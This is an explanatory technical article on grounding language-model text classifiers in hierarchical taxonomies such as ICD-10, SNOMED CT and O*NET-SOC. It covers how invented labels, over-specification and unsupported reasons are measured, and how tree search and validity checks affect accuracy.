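# Knowledge trees as grounding for language-model classifiers: how far they reduce hallucination

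## What is a knowledge tree, and what does it mean to ground a classifier in one?

Text classification assigns labels from a fixed list to pieces of text, such as a disease code to a hospital discharge summary or a tariff number to a description of goods. An LLM classifier is a large language model prompted or trained to do this. A knowledge tree is a hierarchy of categories from broad to specific, in which each category has a description and often rules for its use. Grounding a classifier in such a tree means making its decisions depend on supplied knowledge that a person or a program can check, and not only on what the model memorised in training. Developers do this because language models sometimes output labels that do not exist, add details that the input lacks, or make up reasons for their choices.

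### Why a language model can name a label that does not exist

A conventional classifier can choose the wrong label but cannot output a non-existent one, because its last layer has outputs only for the labels on a fixed list. In the standard form, described in *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025), an encoder, a neural network that turns text into numbers, reduces the input to a vector h. The output layer is a matrix W with one row for each label, and the prediction is softmax(Wh), where softmax converts the rows' scores into probabilities that sum to one. The program then looks up the name of the label with the highest probability. Where several labels can apply at once, engineers replace the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each listed label, as Kasliwal and Singh (2026) did for the conventional models they tested at eBay in *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation*.

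A language model writes its label as text, one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. The probability of a label Y for an input X is the product P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × …, where each token can be any in the model's vocabulary. Kasliwal and Singh's language models had a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens and had to choose from 112 conversation topics, but nothing in the product restricts the output to those topics. Models are especially prone to inventing codes. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) point out that a model building an identifier token by token can produce one that looks plausible but does not exist.

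*Beyond Generative Decoding* (2026) isolates the effect of the output step by reading a sentiment score from the same model in two ways, as written text and through a small numerical output layer. The written text can lack a number or give one outside the permitted range of −3 to +3, but neither failure can occur with the numerical layer.

At eBay, Kasliwal and Singh's largest model, with 8 billion parameters, produced labels outside the list for 100 of 39,172 test messages, or 0.26%. Most of its 29 invented labels sounded sensible, such as "shipping-issue" and "return-issue", which makes them easy to overlook. The 1-billion-parameter model produced labels outside the list in only 42 cases, so greater size did not help. In production, eBay maps frequently invented labels to the nearest real label or discards them. eBay fine-tuned these models on the same list of labels it tested them on,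 so these rates are a poor guide to how often a model given only a prompt would invent labels.

People accept the risk because language models have advantages over conventional classifiers. A conventional classifier treats a label as a row number, so adding a category means retraining the output layer. A language model can use a label's description, handle a new category without changes to its architecture, and give a reason for its choice, though it may have made that reason up.

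### One branch of a real tree

Much of the research on this subject uses the International Classification of Diseases, published by the World Health Organization, as its tree. *Acute upper respiratory infections*, a page in the British NHS's online copy of the tenth revision (ICD-10), shows one branch. At the top is Chapter X, diseases of the respiratory system (J00 to J99). It contains a block for acute upper respiratory infections (J00 to J06), which includes J00, "Acute nasopharyngitis [common cold]".

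Each of these entries is a node, and each link from a node to the one above it means "is a", so the common cold is an acute upper respiratory infection, which is a respiratory disease. J00 has no children, so it is a leaf, and usually only a leaf can serve as a final label. Leaves can be at different depths. J01, acute sinusitis, is next to J00 but divides further, into J01.0 for the maxillary sinus, J01.1 for the frontal sinus and so on, ending with J01.9 for cases where the doctor has not specified a sinus. *Automated clinical coding using off-the-shelf large language models* (Boyle, Kascenas and colleagues, 2023) reports 96,000 codes in the American edition, ICD-10-CM, of which 73,000 are assignable and the rest are parents.

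The words "Acute nasopharyngitis [common cold]" are the node's description, and the notes beneath are its usage rules, which list what the code includes and excludes. J00 includes acute nasal catarrh but excludes allergic rhinitis, which is coded under J30.1–J30.4. A model can't derive some of these rules from general medical knowledge, so it must either have memorised them or read them. For example, if a doctor writes only "nasopharyngitis", the code is J00, but if the doctor writes only "rhinitis", the code is J31.0, which also covers chronic rhinitis. Rules also appear at more than one level of the tree. The block J00–J06 has its own exclusion, for a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which a program that retrieved only the text of J00 would miss.

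A knowledge graph also stores facts as nodes and links, but its links can be of many types and join any two nodes, so a virus, a drug and a symptom may all connect to one disease. In a tree, each node has one parent, so there is exactly one path from the root to each leaf. A classifier can therefore choose a label through a series of smaller choices among siblings. Real trees can also have links across branches, which is in effect what the exclusion notes in ICD-10 are. For example, a sore throat due to herpes simplex has the code B00.2, which is in a different chapter from the other sore throats.

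A store of plain text, such as a coding manual split into passages for a search engine, can hold the same descriptions and rules as the tree, but it lacks an explicit list of the permitted labels and their parents. A passage can give a model the rule that J00 excludes allergic rhinitis. A program can establish that J01.5 does not exist with one lookup in the tree, but cannot easily do so from the passages.

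### Kinds of error

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent output that is factually wrong or that external evidence does not support. They add that it occurs less often when a model selects from a limited set of options, as in sentiment analysis. A sentiment classifier may have three labels, so this is less reassuring for a classifier with 73,000. The general definition also does not distinguish between faults that need different remedies.

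Suppose a doctor writes only "acute sinusitis for three days". The correct ICD-10 code is J01.9, acute sinusitis, unspecified. A classifier could go wrong in any of these ways:

| Error | Example of output | The fault |
|---|---|---|
| Format hallucination (malformed label) | J-019 | No ICD-10 code has this form |
| Taxonomy hallucination (non-existent label) | J01.5 | The form is right, but J01 has no such child |
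| Mismatched description | J01.1, acute maxillary sinusitis | J01.1 is the frontal sinus |
| Over-specification | J01.0, acute maxillary sinusitis | The doctor did not name a sinus |
| Ordinary wrong label | J02.9, acute pharyngitis | The code is real, but for another illness |
| Unsupported reason | J01.9, because of the patient's facial pain | The code is right, but the doctor recorded no pain |
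| Unfaithful explanation | J01.9, with the correct rule | The model chose the code for some other reason, such as its place in a list |

A program can often catch a malformed label without consulting the tree. In SNOMED CT, the clinical vocabulary that Born and colleagues used, the last digit of every identifier is a checksum computed from the others, so most random strings fail this check. A malformed answer can also be a real code from another vocabulary. For the blood measurement MCV, GPT-5.2 sometimes gave 787-2, which is a suitable code in LOINC, a vocabulary for laboratory tests, but is not a SNOMED CT code. Publishers also retire codes that models continue to produce, so a well-formed label may no longer exist.

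The mismatched description is the easiest error to miss. In 2023 Boyle and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to act as a clinical coder, as a baseline for a method of searching the tree. One of its answers was C63.2 with the description "Malignant neoplasm of left testis". But C63.2 is cancer of the scrotum, and testicular cancer has its own category, C62, as the NHS's *Chapter II* shows. The code exists and the description names a real disease, so checking either one alone would not reveal the error. If the hospital's software stores only the code, it will record a patient with testicular cancer as having cancer of the scrotum.

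Over-specification resembles what Alansari and Luqman call extrinsic hallucination, where a model adds material that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The added detail may be true. The patient in the example may well have maxillary sinusitis, but nobody could know that from the doctor's words, so a classifier that outputs J01.0 is guessing.

Errors in the stated reason are independent of errors in the label, as the last two rows of the table illustrate. A reader can detect an unsupported reason by comparing it with the input and the tree. An unfaithful explanation leaves no such trace, because every statement in it may be true. Detecting it takes an experiment, for example removing the fact that the model cited and observing whether the label changes. (Alansari and Luqman use "faithfulness" in another sense, for agreement between the output and the input or instructions.)

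### What F1 measures

F1, the usual score for a classifier, does not distinguish among these errors. For a given label, precision is the share of the classifier's assignments that are correct, and recall is the share of cases with that true label that the classifier labels correctly. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

There are two ways to average F1 over many labels. Micro-F1 pools all the assignments and counts each one equally. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual labels, so a label with three cases counts as much as one with three thousand. If 90 of 100 patients have colds and 10 have croup, a classifier that always answers J00, the code for a cold, has a micro-F1 of 0.90. Its F1 is about 0.95 for colds and zero for croup, so its macro-F1 is about 0.47.

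Macro-F1 matters for large trees because most of their labels are rare. On a list of 10 conversation topics, DeBERTa-V3, a conventional classifier, scored higher than Kasliwal and Singh's 8-billion-parameter language model. When Kasliwal and Singh expanded the list to 112 topics, DeBERTa-V3's macro-F1 fell from 0.54 to 0.35, while the language model's stayed at 0.47. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels, so the scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, not with human judges.

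In micro-F1, the non-existent code J01.5 counts as one false assignment, just as the valid but wrong code J02.9 does. Neither micro-F1 nor macro-F1 takes account of the reasons a model gives. Researchers who want to measure how much a model fabricates have to do so separately.

### Where the tree enters, and the claim to test

There are four places for a tree in an LLM classifier:

- The model descends the tree, choosing among the children of one node at a time until it reaches a leaf.
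- A search program retrieves a handful of candidate labels from the tree, and the model picks one.
- While the model writes, a program blocks every token that cannot lead to a label in the tree, a technique known as constrained decoding.
- The model answers freely, and a program or a second model then checks the answer against the tree.

The claim that these methods reduce fabrication needs testing, but for non-existent labels, part of it follows from logic. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) describes a system for ICD-10 coding that rejects any code missing from the official codebook, so every code it assigns is in the codebook, however badly its other components perform. The paper distinguishes "Type I" hallucination, a code that does not exist, from "Type II", a real code for a condition the patient does not have. Its proof covers only Type I, so a system that assigned the same valid code to every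 patient would also satisfy it.

*Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) reports a case in which a model misread a haemoglobin result as haemoglobin A1c, a test of long-term blood sugar, and gave the patient a diabetes code. In another case, the model chose R78.71 (abnormal level of lead in the blood) instead of R79.9 (unspecified abnormality of blood chemistry). In the study's near misses, the model found roughly the right part of the tree but chose the wrong code. Most of these errors were at the leaves or one level above them, where codes may differ only in specifying left or right.

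Other mistakes in the same study broke coding rules. The models often coded a symptom when the record already gave its cause, and they coded suspected conditions, although outpatient coders should record only confirmed ones. The patient may have had the symptom, making the code both valid and accurate, but a coder would still delete it. A tree that contains only codes and names cannot prevent such a mistake, but if it also includes the rules, the model has a chance to apply them.

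## How is hallucination counted when the output is a label, and how common is it without grounding?

Researchers measure fabrication separately from F1, as a rate, and two studies can get different rates for the same behaviour if they divide by different totals.

### Malformed and non-existent labels

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction*, distinguish format from taxonomy hallucination in customs codes. Each gives a rate that applies to any tree:

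- Format hallucination rate = outputs that do not have the form of a label ÷ all outputs
- Taxonomy hallucination rate = well-formed outputs that do not exist in the tree ÷ all outputs

A program can calculate both without knowing the right answers. It needs a pattern, such as "six digits", for the first and a list of the labels in the tree for the second. A hospital or customs broker can therefore run these checks on every output, including the many that no one reviews.

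The pattern should allow for extra text around the code. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) reports that models often put extra notes or programming-style comments in the diagnosis code field. A strict pattern would count "J02.0 # strep throat" as malformed, although deleting the comment leaves a usable code. One output in the same study, Z99.999W, has the form of an American ICD-10 code but matches no entry.

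Some researchers accept any code in the tree as valid, while others accept only codes that a hospital may bill, which excludes most parent codes. Accepting retired codes is a common mistake. Publishers usually keep them in the file and mark them as inactive, so a program that checks only whether a code is in the file will accept them.

The coding system affects whether an invented label counts as malformed or as a taxonomy hallucination. In most of the tests that Born and colleagues ran on SNOMED CT, more than 99% of the invented identifiers had a wrong check digit, so they count as malformed. ICD-10 has no check digit, so a similar invented code would usually count as a taxonomy hallucination. Comparisons between the two systems should therefore use the sum of both rates.

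Neither rate measures whether a real label is correct. In *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, a model misread a haemoglobin result and assigned a diabetes code that would pass both checks.

### Answers outside the supplied candidates

A model that receives a list of candidates may still answer with a code that is not on it, or with one that does not exist at all, as *A Survey of Large Language Models in Medicine* (2023) notes. The corresponding rate is:

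- Out-of-candidate rate = answers that are not on the supplied list ÷ answers given with a list

A program can also calculate the out-of-candidate rate if the system records which candidates it showed for each input. The rate measures whether the model followed instructions, not whether its label was correct. If the search program left the correct label off the list, a model that picks a candidate is certain to be wrong, while a model that recalls the correct label from memory raises the rate. The rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the list contained the correct label.

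### Details that the input lacks

- Over-specification rate = labels with a detail that the input does not support ÷ valid labels assigned

American coding guidelines provide a standard for this. The prompt in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026) cites guideline I.B.18 and instructs the model to use the unspecified code unless the note explicitly documents the subtype.

Applying that standard requires a person or a second language model to read the note and decide whether it supports the details in the label. Suppose a classifier assigns J01.0, acute maxillary sinusitis. Looking up the code in the tree confirms that it exists, but the tree contains no information about this patient. A program could search the note for the word "maxillary", but it would wrongly reject a note that says "acute antritis", another name for the same illness, and wrongly accept one that says "no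 tenderness over the maxillary sinus".

Such judges often disagree. In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2024), two physicians scored how close each wrong code was in meaning to the right one. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect), was 0.60 for ICD-10-CM codes and 0.46 for procedure codes. The physicians only had to compare two short descriptions, which is probably easier than searching a long note for evidence of a subtype. Three automatic measures of similarity agreed poorly with the physicians' scores, so they would be weak substitutes.

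Comparing the output with a reference label takes less work. If the classifier chose a child of the reference code, it may have added a detail. The automated analyser in *LearnActCoder* (2026) sorts disagreements with the reference codes into types, including errors of specificity. However, it attributed 24.9% of 1,028 disagreements to apparent gaps in the documentation, typically because the discharge summary alone did not seem to support the reference code. A classifier that keeps strictly to the note will be marked wrong in such cases.

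The over-specification rate also doesn't count codes that are too general. A classifier that answers J01.9 for every case of sinusitis never over-specifies, even when the doctor has named the sinus. In a sample that physicians reviewed for Soroush and colleagues, 18.5% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's wrong ICD-10-CM codes were wrong only because they were too general.

### Quotes that are not in the input

Many systems ask the model to quote the words that justify its label, which allows a partial check on the stated reason:

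- Verbatim-quote rate = quotes found word for word in the input ÷ quotes given

A word-for-word check of quotes needs some tolerance, because a strict comparison would reject genuine quotes over trivial differences. For example, clinical notes run over many lines, while models usually write a quote on one line. *EviGen* (2026), a system that writes clinical rationales, therefore converts the quote and the note to lower case with uniform characters and single spaces, then calculates a similarity score.

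The cut-off for that score changes the result. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted facts from scientific papers and supplied a quote for each. At a cut-off of 80% similarity, 7.7% of the quotes failed the check, compared with 6.1% at 70%. Leaving out quotes from tables and figures reduced failures much more, to 1.4% at the 80% cut-off. Converting PDF tables into text may have caused much of the apparent fabrication.

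A genuine quote can still be poor evidence. If a note says "no evidence of sinusitis", a classifier can quote the word "sinusitis" in support of J01.9 and pass the check. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put 222 questions about four clinical guidelines to 14 models and required a verbatim quote for every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98.0% of its claims, but a model acting as judge rated only 37.1% of them as fully supported by their quotes. Most of the others were partially supported. Full support rose to 85.1% when the researchers searched the same sections for better quotes, so the guidelines often contained the missing evidence. The models answered in prose, and a single code may be easier to support than a sentence of medical advice.

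The verbatim-quote rate also excludes claims for which the model gives no quote, so a model can improve its rate by quoting less. Claude Haiku 4.5 left many claims without a quote, so although 69.0% of its quotes were verbatim, only 56.5% of its claims had a verbatim quote. Even a perfect rate does not show that the explanation is faithful, because a model can choose a label first and look for a quote afterwards.

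### An invented example: hallucination falls to zero, but error barely changes

Suppose a classifier assigns one code to each of 100 patients. Four codes are malformed, 11 are well formed but do not exist, 30 are valid but wrong, and 55 are right. The format hallucination rate is 4% and the taxonomy hallucination rate is 11%, so 15% of the outputs are invalid. The total error rate is 45%.

The developers then force every output to be a valid code. Of the 15 previously invalid outputs, 5 become the correct code and 10 become a valid but wrong one. The outputs that were already valid do not change.

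| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed | 4 | 0 |
| Non-existent | 11 | 0 |
| Valid but wrong | 30 | 40 |
| Right | 55 | 60 |
| Hallucination (malformed or non-existent) | 15% | 0% |
| Total error | 45% | 40% |

The developers can truthfully report that they have eliminated hallucinated codes, although 40 patients still have a wrong code. If h is the share of outputs that are invalid and r is the share of those that become correct when validity is enforced, total error falls by h × r. Here it falls by 0.15 × 1/3 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Since r cannot exceed 1, enforcing validity alone cannot raise accuracy by more than h, the hallucination rate.

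The change can even do harm. Before it, a simple lookup would have caught the 15 invalid codes, and a clerk could have coded those patients by hand. Only 30 wrong codes would have entered the records unnoticed. After it, every code is valid, so the lookup catches nothing and 40 wrong codes enter the records. The accuracy of the codes that pass the lookup falls from 65% (55 of 85) to 60%. Whether the developers should force validity depends on what the hospital would otherwise have done with the invalid codes.

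### How well GPT-4 knew medical codes in 2023

In April 2024, Soroush and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* the best-known test of what models remember about a label tree. They collected the codes that the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York had used over 12 months, gave each model the official description of a code, and asked for the code. The models did not have to interpret a patient's record, so the test measured little besides memory. The researchers queried the models in December 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

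GPT-4 did best, giving exactly the right code for 33.9% of 15,950 ICD-10-CM descriptions, 45.9% of descriptions from the older ICD-9-CM, and 49.8% of those from CPT, the American list of medical procedures. Llama 2 70B did worst, with 1.5% on ICD-10-CM.

Of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM codes, 18.5% did not exist. Because GPT-4 got about two-thirds of the codes wrong, non-existent codes made up about 12% of all its answers. The choice of denominator changes which model has the lower rate. Non-existent codes made up about 14% of all GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, a higher share than GPT-4's, but only 17.3% of its wrong codes, because it made more mistakes overall.

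The other 54% of GPT-4's answers were real codes with the wrong meaning. Even if a program had corrected every non-existent code, GPT-4's accuracy would have risen only from 34% to 46%.

When GPT-4 gave a wrong code, the longest run of correct characters was most often three. The first three characters of an ICD-10-CM code give the category, so GPT-4 often placed a disease in roughly the right part of the tree but got the exact code wrong. Soroush and colleagues attribute this partly to tokenisation, which splits a code into fragments that do not match the levels of the tree. They also found descriptions for which no wording of the prompt produced the right code.

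GPT-4 did much better on common codes. In a sample of 200 ICD-10-CM codes, weighted by how often the hospitals used them, it got 75.5% exactly right. That figure is closer than 33.9% to what a hospital would see with typical patients, because most codes in the list are rarely used.

Real coding is also harder because a coder must first find the relevant facts in a long record. Mount Sinai warned that the models could perform worse in practice than on this artificial task. But Soroush and colleagues did not let the models search for codes or use other tools.

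### Newer models still invent codes

Born and colleagues tested three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on SNOMED CT. In the version closest to a memory test, the model received a hospital discharge summary with certain phrases marked and had to give the SNOMED CT identifier for each. All three still made up identifiers in 14% to 19% of their answers.

The table below converts the results of both studies into shares of all answers. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

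| Model | Task | Right | Real but wrong | Non-existent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | ICD-10-CM code from its description | 2% | 69% | 30% |
| Gemini Pro | same | 5% | 60% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | same | 18% | 68% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | same | 34% | 54% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | SNOMED CT identifier for a marked phrase | 30% | 56% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | same | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | same | 39% | 42% | 19% |

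The two halves of the table cover different tasks, so they do not show a trend over time. A SNOMED CT identifier is a string of digits with no obvious meaning, whereas an ICD-10-CM code begins with a letter and digits that show its chapter and category. However, all seven models gave more real but wrong codes than non-existent ones.

For the three newer models, the last column is more trustworthy than the other two because whether an identifier exists does not depend on the reference labels. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells medical language software, and they used a commercial engine to add many of those labels. They acknowledge that this favours their own system in any comparison of accuracy.

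The fabrication rate is higher if each distinct identifier counts only once, however often the model used it. By that measure, 38% of GPT-5.2's identifiers in this test did not exist, along with 34% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 53% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. (Born and colleagues call this the macro-averaged rate, although, unlike macro-F1, it is not an average over labels.) The rate is higher because real identifiers recur often, while most invented ones appear only once or a few times. eBay's remedy of mapping frequently invented labels to real ones would therefore catch only a small share of the distinct invented identifiers here.

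About another 4% to 5% of the distinct identifiers were real but retired, and Born and colleagues counted these separately from the invented ones. The models also mixed in identifiers from extensions to SNOMED CT, including ones made for Britain's National Health Service and for Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare company. Such an identifier may be useless in another hospital's software even if it is valid in the organisation that created it.

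How often the models invented an identifier for a concept had almost no relation to how common the concept was in clinical records (a correlation of −0.04, where 0 means no relation). They invented identifiers slightly more often for concepts deeper in the hierarchy (a correlation of 0.09). The phrases with the most invented identifiers were abbreviations from routine blood tests, such as MCH, MCV and RDW, even though these have real identifiers.

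When the models picked out the medical terms themselves and identified them by their wording, they invented 11% to 18% of the identifiers, a slightly smaller share than when they had to answer for every marked phrase. One plausible reason is that they could skip terms they were unsure of. A low hallucination rate may therefore reflect gaps in coverage. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the lowest rate in this version, missed nearly half of the terms in the reference set.

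The makers of these models have since released newer ones, so current rates could be lower.

### Occupations: what changed when the model could see the tree

O*NET-SOC, the US government's classification of occupations, is a much smaller tree, with 1,016 specific occupations. Each has a title, a description and an eight-digit code whose first two digits stand for the major group. The code for data scientists, for example, is 15-2051.00. *A Multi-Stage Framework with Taxonomy-Guided Reasoning for Occupation Classification* (Achananuparp and Lim, 2025) first tested how much of this tree seven models had memorized, and then whether supplying the tree made up for what they had not memorized.

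In the memory test, run in October 2024, a model received an occupation's title and had to give its code, or the reverse. In an easier version, it chose from five options, two of which were wrong answers from the same major group. Guessing would score 20% there.

GPT-4o recalled 91% of the codes, but Llama 3 8B recalled only 8%. All seven models were better at naming the two-digit major group than the full code. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for instance, got 73% of the groups right and 10% of the codes. Giving the title for a code was harder still, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did it correctly for only 0.2% of occupations. Every model did better on the eight-digit codes when it had options to choose from, so some models had partial knowledge that they could not turn into a complete code unaided.

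Achananuparp and Lim then gave the five cheaper models a practical task, to assign an occupation to each of 11,920 job records consisting of a job title and a company name. Their full system has three steps:

1. The model proposes an occupation and gives a reason. The prompt includes a worked example whose reason is the official description of the occupation.
2. A search program compares the proposal and the reason with the descriptions in O*NET-SOC, and retrieves the ten most similar occupations.
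3. The model ranks these ten, and the first is its answer.

The next table compares this system with the same models working from memory, with an example that did not use the tree.

| Model | Codes recalled from titles | Job records right, from memory | Job records right, with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% | 50% | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55% | not tested | not tested |
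| Claude Instant 1.2 | 38% | 29% | 76% |
| Mistral Small | 22% | 9% | 77% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10% | 7% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8% | 9% | 76% |

The best and worst of the five models were 43 percentage points apart when they worked from memory, but only 5 points apart with the tree. Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from last place to second, which suggests that it could already interpret the jobs well enough and had mainly lacked the codes.

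Achananuparp and Lim also tested the system with parts removed. Without the search step, including an official description in the worked example made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 49% with it and 50% without it. This is expected, since one example cannot teach a model a thousand codes. With the search step, including the description raised GPT-3.5 Turbo from 77% to 81% and Mistral Small from 65% to 77%, probably because the models then wrote reasons that resembled the official descriptions and were easier to match. Without the final ranking, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 81% to 66%.

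These scores depend on GPT-4o's judgment because the job records had no reliable labels. For each record, GPT-4o chose the best answer from those the competing methods proposed. Its choices had an 82% correlation with those of one human annotator on 100 records. If every method missed the right occupation, GPT-4o could answer that none applied, but it could not supply the right one. The differences between methods are probably too large to come from the judge alone, but the exact percentages are less reliable. Achananuparp and Lim also did not count non-existent codes separately, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from eliminating them.

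GPT-4o's score of 91% shows that a strong model can memorize nearly all of a small tree. Memory is a much weaker substitute for a lookup with the assignable part of ICD-10-CM, which is about 70 times larger.

### Tariff codes: the last four digits

American importers must give a ten-digit tariff code for their goods. The first six digits are international and the last four are specific to the United States. *ATLAS* (Yuvraj and Devarakonda, 2025) tested several models on 200 products from past US customs rulings, without giving them the tariff schedule.

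GPT-5-Thinking got all ten digits right for 25% of the products and the first six right for 55.5%. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 13.5% and 31%. The open models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B got all ten digits right for fewer than 3%.

Yuvraj and Devarakonda then fine-tuned LLaMA-3.3-70B on about 18,000 other rulings to produce ATLAS, which got 40% of the ten-digit codes right, well ahead of GPT-5-Thinking. But on the first six digits ATLAS scored 57.5%, a lead of only four products out of 200, which could easily be chance. When GPT-5-Thinking had the first six digits right, it completed the code correctly 45% of the time, compared with 70% for ATLAS. ATLAS's advantage was mostly in knowing the national digits (the last four), which a model could instead read from the schedule.

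The test may not represent ordinary imports. Importers ask for rulings when a classification is in doubt, so the products are harder to classify than average. But the product descriptions may make the task easier, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them from the text of the rulings, with access to the correct code, and they may highlight details that an importer would omit. Yuvraj and Devarakonda work for Flexify.AI, a company with a tariff classification product. They counted correct digits but did not check whether the wrong codes existed, so their results don't include a hallucination rate.

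No one appears to have published a comparable test of how well the leading models of 2026 know tariff codes unaided.

### Why general hallucination benchmarks say little about classifiers

Benchmarks for hallucination usually concern free text. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) summarises researchers' definitions of hallucination, which cover statements that contradict known facts, the user's input, or the model's own earlier output. These definitions do not fit labels well. The code J01.5 is wrong because a particular edition of ICD-10 does not contain it, though another edition might. The code makes no claim about the world that a fact-checker could refute. A model can know a great deal about sinusitis without knowing which codes the World Health Organization has assigned to its subtypes.

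Free text is also harder to score. Born and colleagues note that in open-ended writing it is often unclear whether an added statement is an error or a reasonable inference. A benchmark score therefore depends partly on where its designers drew that line. A non-existent label is clearly an error, but an over-specific one could be a reasonable inference. Whether it counts as an error depends on the coding rules, which are often stricter than common sense.

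Free text also lets a model express uncertainty, for example when asked about a rare disease. A classifier whose output field accepts only a code cannot do this unless its designers provide a way to abstain. A model that is cautious in conversation may therefore invent codes when it must return one for every input.

General medical ability does not guarantee good coding either. Meditron3-70B, an open language model adapted to medicine, performs well on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. In *Performance evaluation of Meditron3-70B in medical coding*, Galland-Decker, Usenbacher and colleagues tested it at Lausanne University Hospital in late 2024. They wrote 200 fictitious descriptions of emergency patients and asked the model for SNOMED CT and ICD-10 codes. Two physicians and three nurses rated its responses on a five-point scale, with 4 or 5 counting as acceptable.

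Only 2% of the responses were acceptable for relevance and completeness, but the raters gave the model high marks for understanding the question in 76% of cases and for awareness of the context in 86%. A response with one correct code and one missing code could fail, and the raters did not count invented codes, so the 2% is not an accuracy rate. Soroush and colleagues found a similar contrast with GPT-4, which could follow the medical content and still fail to produce the right codes.

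## What happens when the model goes down the tree one level at a time?

ICD-10-CM has too many codes to list in a prompt for every patient, but the children of any one node fit easily. A model that descends the tree can therefore read the official descriptions on the way instead of recalling codes from memory, and a program can restrict it to nodes that exist. But one wrong choice near the top can prevent it from reaching the correct label.

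### The tree search of 2023

Boyle and colleagues used this idea to code medical case notes without training a model for the task. Their program works as follows:

1. It puts the case note in a prompt, together with the descriptions of the chapters of ICD-10-CM.
2. The model answers yes or no for each description, depending on whether the note mentions anything related to it, and gives a short reason for each yes.
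3. The program matches the lines marked yes to the descriptions it supplied. If a matching code is a leaf, it goes on the list of answers. If it has children, it joins a queue.
4. The program takes the first code from the queue and repeats steps 1 to 3 with that code's children.
5. When the queue is empty, or after 50 prompts, the program returns the list of answers.

For a patient with a cold, the model should output "yes" for respiratory diseases, then for acute upper respiratory infections, then for "Acute nasopharyngitis [common cold]", which is a leaf. A single path takes about four steps. Most patients have several conditions, so the search follows several paths. Some notes would have needed more than 100 prompts without the limit.

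In this method, the model writes only descriptions, never codes. It therefore cannot invent a code, or attach one to the wrong disease as GPT-4 did with C63.2 when Boyle and colleagues only told it to act as a clinical coder. A made-up description has no effect because it matches nothing on the program's list. The program looks for longer descriptions first because a shorter one can be part of a longer one. For example, "Legionnaires' disease" (A48.1) also appears in "Nonpneumonic Legionnaires' disease" (A48.2).

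Boyle and colleagues tested the search on 250 Spanish case notes in English translation, which contained 1,767 different codes. They used the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results are dated. "Plain prompt" in the table means the instruction to act as a clinical coder. PLM-ICD is a conventional classifier that other researchers had trained on American hospital records.

| Model | Method | Precision (micro) | Recall (micro) | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
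|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Plain prompt | 0.161 | 0.242 | 0.193 | 0.195 |
| GPT-4 | Tree search | 0.087 | 0.331 | 0.138 | 0.225 |
| GPT-3.5 | Plain prompt | 0.155 | 0.163 | 0.159 | 0.136 |
| GPT-3.5 | Tree search | 0.159 | 0.206 | 0.179 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 70B | Plain prompt | 0.033 | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| Llama 2 70B | Tree search | 0.039 | 0.173 | 0.064 | 0.144 |
| PLM-ICD | Trained classifier | 0.225 | 0.213 | 0.219 | 0.216 |

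With the tree, GPT-4 found a third of the correct codes instead of a quarter, and its macro-F1 was the highest in the table. The tree helps with rare codes because a model that reads the codes' descriptions can assign a code it has not seen before. Llama 2, which had memorized the fewest codes (almost none), gained the most, with its macro-F1 rising from 0.006 to 0.144.

But more than 90% of the codes that GPT-4 assigned with the tree were wrong, so its micro-F1 fell. GPT-4 often wrongly assigned several similar leaves at once. For one patient, it chose both B27.89 (mononucleosis with complications) and B27.80 (mononucleosis without complications). Both codes exist, and both descriptions relate to something in the note, so "yes" was a fair answer to the question in the prompt. The prompt did not include the rule that the two codes exclude each other. Boyle and colleagues suggested adding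 the coding rules to the search.

The original design still performed poorly with a stronger model. In *Enhancing LLM Medical Coding with Structured External Knowledge*, Gan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) re-ran the same search with GPT-5 on American hospital records and got a micro-F1 of only 0.22.

### How errors compound

The search can reach a leaf only if the model says yes to every one of its ancestors. Suppose that the model recognises the right node with probability r at each of d levels, and that its mistakes at different levels are independent. The share of correct leaves it finds is then:

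leaf recall = r × r × … × r = r^d

If the model's recall is r = 0.9 at each of five levels, its leaf recall is 0.9^5 = 0.59, so it misses about two codes in five. To find 90% of the leaves, it would need recall of about 98% at each level.

Boyle and colleagues measured how GPT-4's recall fell as the search moved down the tree. The search reached the right chapter for 83.5% of the correct codes and the right block for 50.1%, so when it had reached the right chapter, it went on to the right block only 60% of the time (50.1 / 83.5). Precision also fell, from 67.7% for chapters to 32.1% for blocks, because each chapter opened by mistake gives the model a new list of irrelevant descriptions that it may wrongly accept.

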